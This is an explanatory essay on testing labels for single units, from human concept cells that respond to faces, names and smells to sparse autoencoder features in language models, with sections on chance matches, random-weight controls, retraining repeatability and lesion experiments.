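Written and spoken names are a demanding test of invariance because they look and sound nothing like a face. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, tested patients with pictures and both kinds of name. A cell in the hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein and to nothing else in the session. The Winfrey cell also fired to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, though less strongly, according to the original description quoted by Roy (2013) in *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

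These cells show that such invariance exists, but not how common it is. Of the 314 units in a study by Niediek and colleagues that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27 percent) also responded to the matching written name. The share was 43 percent in the amygdala (40 of 93), 32 percent in the hippocampus (31 of 98) and 12 percent in the parahippocampal cortex (15 of 123).

The researchers call only these 86 units concept cells. The other 228 may respond to something visual, or their response to the name may have been too weak to detect. Either way, the data so far support only a label such as "this picture of Stonehenge" for them, not "Stonehenge".

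Researchers can also test concept cells during recall, when neither a picture nor a name is on the screen. The patients learned a story built from the pictures that had made the cells fire, then recalled its items in order. In the five seconds before each picture reappeared as feedback, concept cells in the amygdala and hippocampus fired more if the patient was recalling the cell's own concept. Concept cells in the parahippocampal cortex showed no significant increase.

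A few cells respond to smells as well. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word "banana". A neuron in the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells, responded to liquorice in the same three forms. It also responded to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets, so "liquorice" may be too narrow a label for what the neuron responds to.

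### Whether the response reveals which picture it was

Early studies showed each picture about six times, which was too few to compare the responses to different pictures of one person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each picture 30 times. They used three pictures of each person or thing, along with its written and spoken name, and found that 35 of 450 units responded. Some units responded to more than one identity, so there were 47 pairs of a unit and an identity it responded to.

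In 77 percent of the pairings, the unit responded more to the identity's three pictures than to pictures of others. In 38 percent it responded to the written name, in 45 percent to the spoken name, and in 28 percent it passed all three tests. The figure for written names is close to that of Niediek and colleagues outside the parahippocampal cortex (71 of 191, or 37 percent), although the two studies selected units differently.

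The team then took pairs of stimuli that had both activated a unit and tested whether the two responses differed.

| Pair of stimuli for the same identity | Strength differed | Timing differed |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

A decoder, a program that guesses the stimulus from a unit's spike count, could distinguish between the pictures that activated the unit for only 7 of the 35 units. It could distinguish the identities that activated the unit from those that didn't for 33. Most of these units therefore carried little detectable detail about the picture, which comes close to invariance in the strong sense. Across pictures and names, however, many were invariant only in the weak sense.

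The response threshold affects how invariant these cells look. At the usual threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, 134 of the 235 stimuli belonging to effective identities (57 percent) produced a response. Rey and colleagues judged that some of the others had also produced real responses, so they lowered the threshold for these 235 stimuli to four, which raised the count to 159 (68 percent). They kept the stricter threshold for deciding which identities were effective, because relaxing it everywhere added 12 identities with responses that looked very poor. This is a sensible way to find weak responses, but using a lenient threshold for the concept and a strict one for everything else will make any unit look more invariant and more selective. A test of a label should therefore use the same threshold for both.

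### When the story or the task changes

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of sameness, since the experiment may have had too few trials to detect one. An *equivalence test* instead sets a limit on the size of the difference and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used such tests in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* to check whether a cell's response to a person depends on the story in which the person appears.

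Nine patients learned four short stories, two about each of two people or places. In one, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls around Christmas. Of 737 units, 33 responded to one identity more than the other, and only one of these also responded differently to the two stories about the same identity. When patients retold the stories from memory, none of the 22 units that the team could analyse responded differently between stories about the same identity. At least 95 percent of the comparisons without a significant difference passed the equivalence test. A decoder using all the units in a session identified the person or place with 84 percent accuracy on average and the story with 46 percent; chance was 50 percent for each.

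Both stories used the same picture of the person, so their surface features varied less than they could have. This is less of a concern for the recall results, because the patients spoke without seeing the picture. All the people and places were familiar to the patients, and the result might differ for people they had only recently met.

A change of task has more effect. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) asked patients to compare two pictures according to a question such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". They found 597 neurons whose firing depended on the picture. The question made no detectable difference to 511 of these (86 percent), but the other 86 neurons were sensitive to it in some way. One responded only to a hamburger, but more strongly when the question was "Last seen in real life?".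 "Hamburger" is still a fair label for this neuron, though its response is invariant to the question only in the weak sense. Another neuron responded to a train only when the patient had to judge which image was brighter, so "train" is an incomplete label for it.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. One varied the background of a story and the other varied the task the patient performed with the picture, so "invariant to context" is too vague for a finding in one study to be generalized to the other.

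Tasks also complicate the second test, in which the concept changes. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons during a similar comparison task. Of these, 33 responded to a picture of something else when the patient had to compare it with the neuron's preferred concept. These responses are false alarms if judged by the picture on the screen, but probably hits if judged by what the patient was thinking about. A neuron's label should therefore specify whether the patient has to see the concept or only think about it.

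### Cells that respond to associated people

Four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, Rey and colleagues recorded a cell that responded to each of them and to the two together. Such cells fail the second test, but the people who activate any one of them tend to be connected.

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) measured how strong this tendency is in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*. In 24 sessions, patients rated how closely they related 10 to 15 of the pictures to one another. For a larger set of 99 sessions, the researchers estimated association from how often two names appeared together on the web. In the larger set, 261 units responded to more than one picture, and the pictures that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs. One unit in the smaller set responded to three of the patient's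 relatives and two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of them. It did not respond to another relative.

There are three other explanations to consider:

- **The cell represents a category, such as actors.** Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 100 pictures from ten categories and found that units with several effective pictures often responded within one category. They warn that strict thresholds may exaggerate how all-or-none these cells are. But De Falco and colleagues found that, even among actors, the ones who activated the same cell were more closely associated than other actors were.
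- **The second picture reminds the patient of the first.** Responses took 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 in an earlier study in which patients recalled a picture from a cue. Both figures varied widely, so recall could still account for some of the responses.
- **The people look alike.** Three measures of visual similarity explained the responses less well than association did. But resemblance did better when Cao and colleagues measured it with a face-recognition network, so the earlier measures may have missed something.

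If association is the right explanation, the claim that the cell responds to one person and nothing else is false. But widening the label to "Bill Clinton and people associated with him" would generally predict too many responses. De Falco and colleagues estimate that a cell that responds to one picture has only about a 4 percent chance of responding to a strongly associated one, and about a 1 percent chance of responding to a weakly associated one. If we labeled cells in general this way, predictions like a response to Hillary Clinton would be wrong about 96 percent of the time.

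The narrow label can also be wrong. If a person has 25 close associates and each has an independent 4 percent chance of activating the cell, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent (1 − 0.96²⁵). It is better to keep the narrow label, list the exceptions found so far, and mention that more are likely among the person's associates. This works only if one person clearly activates the cell more than the others do. In the recordings that Rey and colleagues reviewed in 2020, a cell's responses to two associated people were usually similar in strength, and differed significantly in only 14 percent of pairs. If a cell responds about equally to Bill Clinton and Hillary Clinton, an accurate description has to name both.

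### Features across languages and scripts

Artificial units can also respond to a concept in several forms. In 2021, OpenAI researchers described a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs of the bridge and to text about it in several languages, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone. These examples show that a unit can respond to different forms of a concept, but they don't measure how often it fails to do so.

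More recent work has measured that rate for language and script. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change every letter without changing the words or their meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the features active at the end of a sentence in each script, using 30 sets of sentences and five Gemma models from Google. It measured their overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of features active on both versions divided by the number active on at least one.

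| Pair of sentences | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If each sentence activated 20 features, an index of 0.58 would mean that the two versions shared about 15, and an index of 0.28 would mean about 9 shared features. Meaning clearly affects the overlap, but so does something that unrelated sentences have in common. For the same sentence in two scripts, the index rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

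*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that text rewritten in the Latin alphabet shared few features with the same language in its native script, which seems to conflict with the Serbian result. But the study examined features chosen for their association with a particular language, and such features are more likely to depend on script than features for a topic are. Romanised text may also be rare in a model's training data, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use.

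High overlap between sets of features doesn't show that any one label is right. Karne (2026) tested labels in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using Gemma 3 27B and 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides. A feature qualified for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and its automatic label described content, such as "political leaders". Karne then checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of that sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it was inactive.

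| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In the deepest layer tested, the features missed about one English paraphrase in 14 and one Serbian Cyrillic sentence in three. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a Cyrillic sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but active on the Latin-script version. The results were much the same for labels from two different language models.

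The gap between English and Serbian arises partly because Karne selected features that had already responded to the sentence in English and Russian, which favours those two languages. Karne describes the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither was used to select features. Misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script at layer 53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.48.

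Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model saw most often in training. In a large public crawl, English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of web pages, Russian of 6 to 7 percent and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent. An estimated 70 percent of Serbian use is in the Latin script. The miss rates rise as the forms become less common, which makes the explanation plausible, but four forms are too few to establish it.

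Karne measured activation only at the final token, so a feature that was active earlier in the Serbian sentence would count as a miss. When a feature did miss, a more general one may have been active instead, so the model may still have had some of the information. A miss rate measures only how often a feature is inactive when the concept is present. A feature that was active at the end of nearly every sentence would qualify easily and almost never miss, so each label also needs a false-alarm rate on unrelated sentences in the same language and script.

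### Reporting the tested range

The rule of three applies only to variations like those sampled. If a feature is active on all 60 paraphrases in a random sample, its miss rate on similar paraphrases is probably 5 percent or less, but its miss rate on translations could be anything.

Even a varied test can leave gaps. Karne's features passed a check with English and Russian, which changed the language, script and wording all at once, but at layer 53 they missed a third of the Serbian sentences written in Cyrillic. Russian is also a Slavic language written in Cyrillic, so the failure occurred even though the script and language family were already covered. Someone who had stopped after English and Russian could have reported invariance to language, script and wording, and would have been wrong about Serbian. People can also deliberately alter an input so that it keeps its meaning but no longer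 activates the feature, and ordinary paraphrases and translations may not reveal that weakness.

A report should therefore list the forms tested and give the results of both tests for each. The example below, again with invented counts, is for the "apologies" feature, with its label revised to cover regret in general.

| Form of the text | Active on expressions of regret | Active on matched passages without regret |
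|---|---|---|
| Modern English, reworded | 53 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Modern French | 48 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Modern Serbian, Cyrillic | 31 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| French letters from the 1800s | 12 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Other languages, speech, pictures | not tested | not tested |

The fourth row combines two changes because a feature can work under each change alone but fail under both together. Five kinds of variation with four versions each give 1,024 combinations, far too many to test thoroughly. A researcher can test a random sample to estimate the average hit rate, and also test the combinations most likely to fail or to matter in use.

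Any summary should report the rows separately, because the average hit rate of 60 percent is far below the rate for modern English and three times the rate for the French letters.

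## Comparing with chance, random networks and repeat runs

Researchers usually pick a unit from thousands or millions of candidates, and with that many, some will match almost any concept by luck. A good match is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with what the same search would find by chance, in an untrained network, or in a repeat run.

### Lucky matches

Suppose a researcher tests a million features for a link with deception and accepts any result that chance alone would produce one time in 1,000 (p = 0.001). Even if no feature is related to deception, about 1,000 will pass. If 1,000 features do track deception and all of them pass, the total will be about 2,000, and about half of those will be unrelated to deception.

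The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match at 5 percent, each of the million features would need a p-value below 0.00000005, which could exclude many real but weak matches. A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false matches on the list. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

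1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable share of false matches, *q*, such as 5 percent.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no more than *q* × *k* / (number of tests).
4. Accept the first *k* features.

If the 1,000 real matches have very small p-values, the list will contain about 1,050 features, of which about 50 are false. The procedure doesn't show which ones are false. It also relies on correct p-values, and the calculated p-values will be too small if the researcher treats neighbouring tokens as independent samples.

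A feature can pass any of these thresholds and still match the concept poorly. Over a million independent tokens, a correlation of 0.005 is five standard deviations from zero, but the concept would explain less than 0.01 percent of the variation in the feature's activation.

Searching many features also inflates the best score. If a feature's activations are pure noise, its area under the ROC curve (AUC) for separating 100 deceptive passages from 100 honest ones will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Among a million such features, the best will have an AUC of about 0.70. Someone who saw only that feature might think it was a moderately good detector of deception.

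The same thing happens when one unit is tested on many stimuli. If a unit's responses to 100 stimuli are pure noise, the strongest will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the unit's mean, and that stimulus will look like its "preferred" one. On fresh data, the stimulus has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming first again.

Recordings from patients involve both kinds of search. A session with 47 units and 94 pictures has about 4,400 unit-picture pairs, so a threshold of p = 0.001 would produce four or five false responses. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a much stricter threshold of five standard deviations. If the noise followed a bell curve, that would give roughly one false response in 800 sessions. But spike counts from a nearly silent cell don't follow a bell curve, so their additional requirement of at least two spikes matters too.

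### Double dipping

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) gave the name *double dipping* to using the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. They warned that this distorts the results and invalidates statistical tests whenever the result is not independent of the selection criterion.

A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. The simulated experiment has four conditions, A to D, and the analysis selects the part of the brain that is more active in A than in D. A and B have the same true effect there, but when the same data are used to select the region and to test it, A appears to produce significantly more activity than B (p < 0.01). Selecting for a large difference between A and D favours places where noise raised activity in A, and the same noise makes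 A look larger than B. The distortion disappears when independent data are used to select the region.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give the example of researchers who find that a manipulation has no overall effect on neurons' firing, then divide the neurons by their firing rate before the manipulation and see an effect. Noise alone can produce this. Suppose every neuron truly fires 10 spikes per second, and the measurements vary by a few spikes. The neurons measured at 8 the first time will average 10 the second time, and so will those measured at 12. The first group will seem to have sped up and the second to have slowed down.

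The usual remedy is to split the data. For a brain cell, a researcher can choose the preferred picture from the odd-numbered showings and measure the response on the even-numbered ones. Researchers can also screen and test in separate sessions, or test a label's wording on passages that weren't used to write it. The test data stop being independent if the researcher reuses them after each revision.

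*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the general claim that using data more than once invalidates statistical inference. A *permutation test* is one valid way to reuse data. In the search for a deception feature, the researcher would shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the 200 passages, search all million features again, and record the best AUC, repeating this 99 times. If the original search's best AUC is higher than all 99 others, luck is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.01), because every repeat had the same chance of finding a lucky match. The selected feature's AUC is still likely to be an overestimate, so measuring how well it detects deception requires new passages.

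### Networks with random weights

Correcting for the number of tests removes chance matches, but a network can also match a concept for reasons unrelated to what it learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correction should remove these correlations. The paper describes a harder problem, in which an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

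Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for such effects in sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several altered versions:

- **Randomised throughout:** every weight replaced with random noise of the same average size and spread as in the trained model.
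- **Randomised except for the embeddings:** the same, but with the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output left in place.
- **Untrained:** the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random vector as input each time a token occurs, so that the same word looks different every time.

A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the labels with the fuzzing test described earlier. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised versions' reconstruction scores also tended to be closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower label scores than the trained one, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken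 and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

One measure did distinguish trained models from randomised ones when the models were larger. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things. In randomised models it stayed low, because many features responded to only one token or a few.

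Part of the explanation may be that text already has the kind of structure that a sparse autoencoder looks for. Any particular word is absent from most text, and the network gives it the same starting vector each time. Suppose that the activations are a sum of a few features, *x* = Σ *fᵢdᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is a feature's activation and *dᵢ* its direction. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = Σ *fᵢ*(*Wdᵢ*)

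The directions have changed, but the same features are active at the same strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. The noise control fits this account, since it breaks the link between a word and its vector. Real networks also apply nonlinear steps, and experiments with small random networks suggest these steps may make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues don't establish which cause matters more.

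They conclude that a high average score for labels isn't enough to show that the features reflect learned computation, and they recommend routine comparison with random networks. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from a trained model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. The first version fixes each feature's direction (the decoder) at a random value. The second lets the direction change during training but keeps its cosine similarity to the random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, at random values and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

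The table gives average results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. *Probing accuracy* measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing would be expected to score 0.5. *Editing* measures whether changing features can change one fact without changing others, for example by changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French.

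| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were 0.88 when the directions stayed near their random starting points, almost as high as the 0.90 for full training. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

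The paper concludes that current measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. It supports this with tests on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth design recovered 43 percent.

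On real activations, full training compares better with the partly random versions than the abstract's figures suggest. For each measure, the abstract compares full training with the partly random version that did best, which is a form of selection. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

"Near random" also leaves directions a lot of freedom to change. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. More importantly, a label describes when a feature is active, and the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature in both versions with random directions. The version with a random encoder is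 the most direct test of whether labels need learned activation patterns, and label scores fell substantially in that version. The paper describes its findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### What these comparisons say about one label

Two autoencoders can have the same average score even if their features are very different. If a feature of a random network is active only on "the", the label "the" is accurate and the high score is correct. If a feature of the trained model is accurately labelled "irony" and scores equally well, the tie is no reason to doubt either label. But it does show that the score can't be used to determine whether a feature required any learning.

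Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that random language models and random autoencoders test different possible sources of apparent meaning. A random language model shows how much of that meaning comes from the text and the network's design, while a partly random autoencoder shows how much the autoencoder had to learn.

A test of one label should compare networks on that label's concept. For "irony", a researcher could find the feature in each of 20 random networks that best detects irony, then score those features and the trained network's feature on new passages. If the trained network's feature beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such tests need not take much computation, and lists alternatives that take less than randomising the whole network, such as resetting one block of layers or shuffling the labels on the stimuli.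 For "Arabic script", a random network may do about as well as a trained one, because the tokens alone reveal the script. The label would still be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the model had learned anything about Arabic.

Beating random alternatives is also not enough to justify a stronger claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained autoencoders on two layers from each of two Pythia models. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. This rule rejected all 16 features that the researchers made as controls that should fail, including random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active.

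They then took the 600 features with the strongest over-representation and tested whether removing each one harmed the model's predictions of that feature's token more than its other predictions. Of the 405 features they could test, 45 percent passed, compared with 0.5 percent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Over-representation therefore helped predict a feature's effect, but more than half of the tested features failed.

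Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. The researchers checked it on directions built so that they should affect a chosen token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions, and 40 percent of the accepted features passed the test. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so the check could not validate the test. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65 percent had the expected effect. The 16 artificial features were also easy to reject, since even the most realistic ones, noisy copies of real features, kept little of the original over-representation.

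### Training the autoencoder again

Training starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations will differ. If a feature reflects something definite in the language model, one might expect it to appear in both. Researchers check this by comparing the features' directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as recurring if some feature in the other autoencoder has a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. A match this close is practically impossible by chance. Among 3,072 random directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, the closest to any given feature would have a similarity of about 0.13.

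Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds and reportedly found only about 30 percent of features in both. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) varies the number of features and the training text, using two models that turn whole texts into vectors.

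| What differed | Share of features that recurred | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, Llama 3 8B | about 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Random seed, five other models | 47–63% | Delisle and Tan |
| 5 million tokens or 500 million | 2% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| 50 million tokens or 500 million | 29% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| About 4,000 features or any of five larger sizes | about 70% | Peng and colleagues |
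| Training text | 26–59% | Peng and colleagues |

The studies used different models, sizes and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For example, Ghosh and colleagues required a one-to-one pairing, which is stricter than allowing several features to share a match.

In Ghosh and colleagues' study, reconstruction improved with much less training data than repeatability did. Autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, even though most of their features had no strict match. They also prove that features will match with enough data under certain conditions, including that only one set of features is best and that training finds it. If several sets are equally good, more data won't determine which one training finds.

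Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They theorize that a language model's activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common. This would explain why many features of a small autoencoder persist in every larger one and why rarer features are less dependable. The 70 percent figure supports the theory, but it comes from small autoencoders, which should contain mainly the common features.

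### Massive activations

In seven of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that features that mattered more to the model were less likely to recur in another run. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They trace this to *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few positions of the activation list, mostly at a few tokens. Because of these values, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers they studied lies along a single direction.

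An autoencoder can rebuild that direction in many ways. Suppose it has to produce the point (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can do this with an activation of 10. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it, with activations of 8.33 each, because their vertical parts cancel. Another run might learn (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If the design limits only the number of active features, it does not favor any one of these solutions. But removing the (0.6, 0.8) feature leaves (5, −6.67), a large error in both coordinates. The feature then looks very important, although its direction was an accident of training.

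The features that jointly represent the dominant direction are only about 1 percent of those in use, but in the worst-affected models they make up most of the top-ranked features. A penalty on total activation, like the one in the original sparse autoencoders, favours using a single feature, because one activation of 10 totals less than two of 8.33. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6 to 95 percent. Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

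Massive activations also make reconstruction scores misleading. An autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. That variance was only about 0.1 percent of the total, so missing a third of it barely affected the score.

Many features still don't recur after these corrections. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred. The reversed ranking never appeared in two Gemma 2 models, in which one direction was less dominant, and about 90 percent of their top 50 features recurred.

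### When a feature does not recur

A feature's label can still be true if the feature doesn't recur in other training runs. The label describes when that particular feature is active, and anyone with the original autoencoder can still measure its hit rate and precision. But the failure to recur weakens the inference from the feature to the language model. If no other run has a feature for apologies, feature 1,204 may still respond to them, but the claim that the model has a separate unit of meaning for apologies needs more support.

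The model may still contain the information in another form. Delisle and Tan describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which individual features often failed to recur, but the sets of directions they spanned largely did. Two people can likewise describe every position on a map with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. In such a case, the direction of one feature is weak evidence of how the model divides up its concepts.

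Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence doesn't validate a feature's meaning, since the same wrong label could fit the same feature in every run. In some models, Delisle and Tan found a feature that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction and recurred every time. It recurred because of the massive activations, so its recurrence would not support a label such as "formal writing" based on its top passages.

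A researcher who wants to make a claim about the model should therefore retrain the autoencoder several times and check each run for features that capture the same concept, as well as for a feature with a similar direction. For the invented "apologies" feature, suppose that three of five new runs contain one feature with a similar hit rate and precision on new passages, while the other two split apologies between a feature for "sorry" and a feature for all other apologies. The original feature's label would still be correct, and the results would support saying that the model's activations distinguish apologies from other text, but not that the model represents all apologies with a single feature.

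## Testing whether the network uses the unit

A feature can have an accurate label and recur in every training run even if the network doesn't use it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a simple case in which two units always have the same activation, but the network's output depends only on the second. The first unit's activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. Recordings of the network's ordinary activity can't distinguish the two units, because their activations never differ.

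The network may not use some sparse autoencoder features, because an autoencoder learns to rebuild all of a layer's activations, including any part that later layers ignore. Testing whether the network uses a feature, a property Pohl and colleagues call functionality, therefore requires an experiment that changes the feature's activation.

### Stimulating and silencing brain cells

Neuroscientists have run such experiments on area MT of the monkey brain, where more than 90 percent of neurons prefer a particular direction of motion. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, trained monkeys to watch a patch of dots and report which of two opposite directions the dots moved in. Some dots moved together and the rest moved at random, so the researchers could make the task harder by reducing the share that moved together.

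After a neurotoxin was injected into MT on one side of its brain, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction as well as before. The impairment was limited to dots in the opposite half of its visual field, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. The monkey therefore depended on MT to judge motion, but MT might only have supplied general excitation to another area that worked out the direction.

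Electrical stimulation addressed that possibility. On half the trials, the researchers stimulated a small cluster of MT cells that preferred the same direction, and the monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction. A general drive would not explain why the shift depended on the cells' preferred direction.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared MT with LIP by recording from both areas and then silencing each with a drug. LIP is an area of the parietal cortex whose cells seem to track a decision as it forms. *Choice probability* measures how well a cell's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same, with 0.5 as chance.

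| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |

The LIP cells predicted the decision much better, yet the monkeys decided almost as well without them. The drug did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the affected side about 9 percent less often. These results don't conflict with the stimulation experiment, which concerned MT.

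Later work makes the LIP result harder to interpret. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as in the earlier study, using four monkeys, and looked separately at the first 100 trials. All four monkeys made fewer choices towards the affected side. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys given the same kind of drug as in the earlier study, it also weakened from one session to the next.

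Other cells had presumably taken over. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of this and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced only part of the relevant tissue. The new result shows that LIP can influence decisions. It gives weaker support to the claim that LIP adds up the evidence for each choice, because silencing LIP mainly biased choices and had inconsistent effects on sensitivity.

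### The same methods on a microprocessor

Even a large effect may be weak evidence of what a part represents. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and the study treated starting up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its "behaviours".

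The researchers removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, because those transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only that game happened to need. A researcher could have wrongly concluded from this result that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

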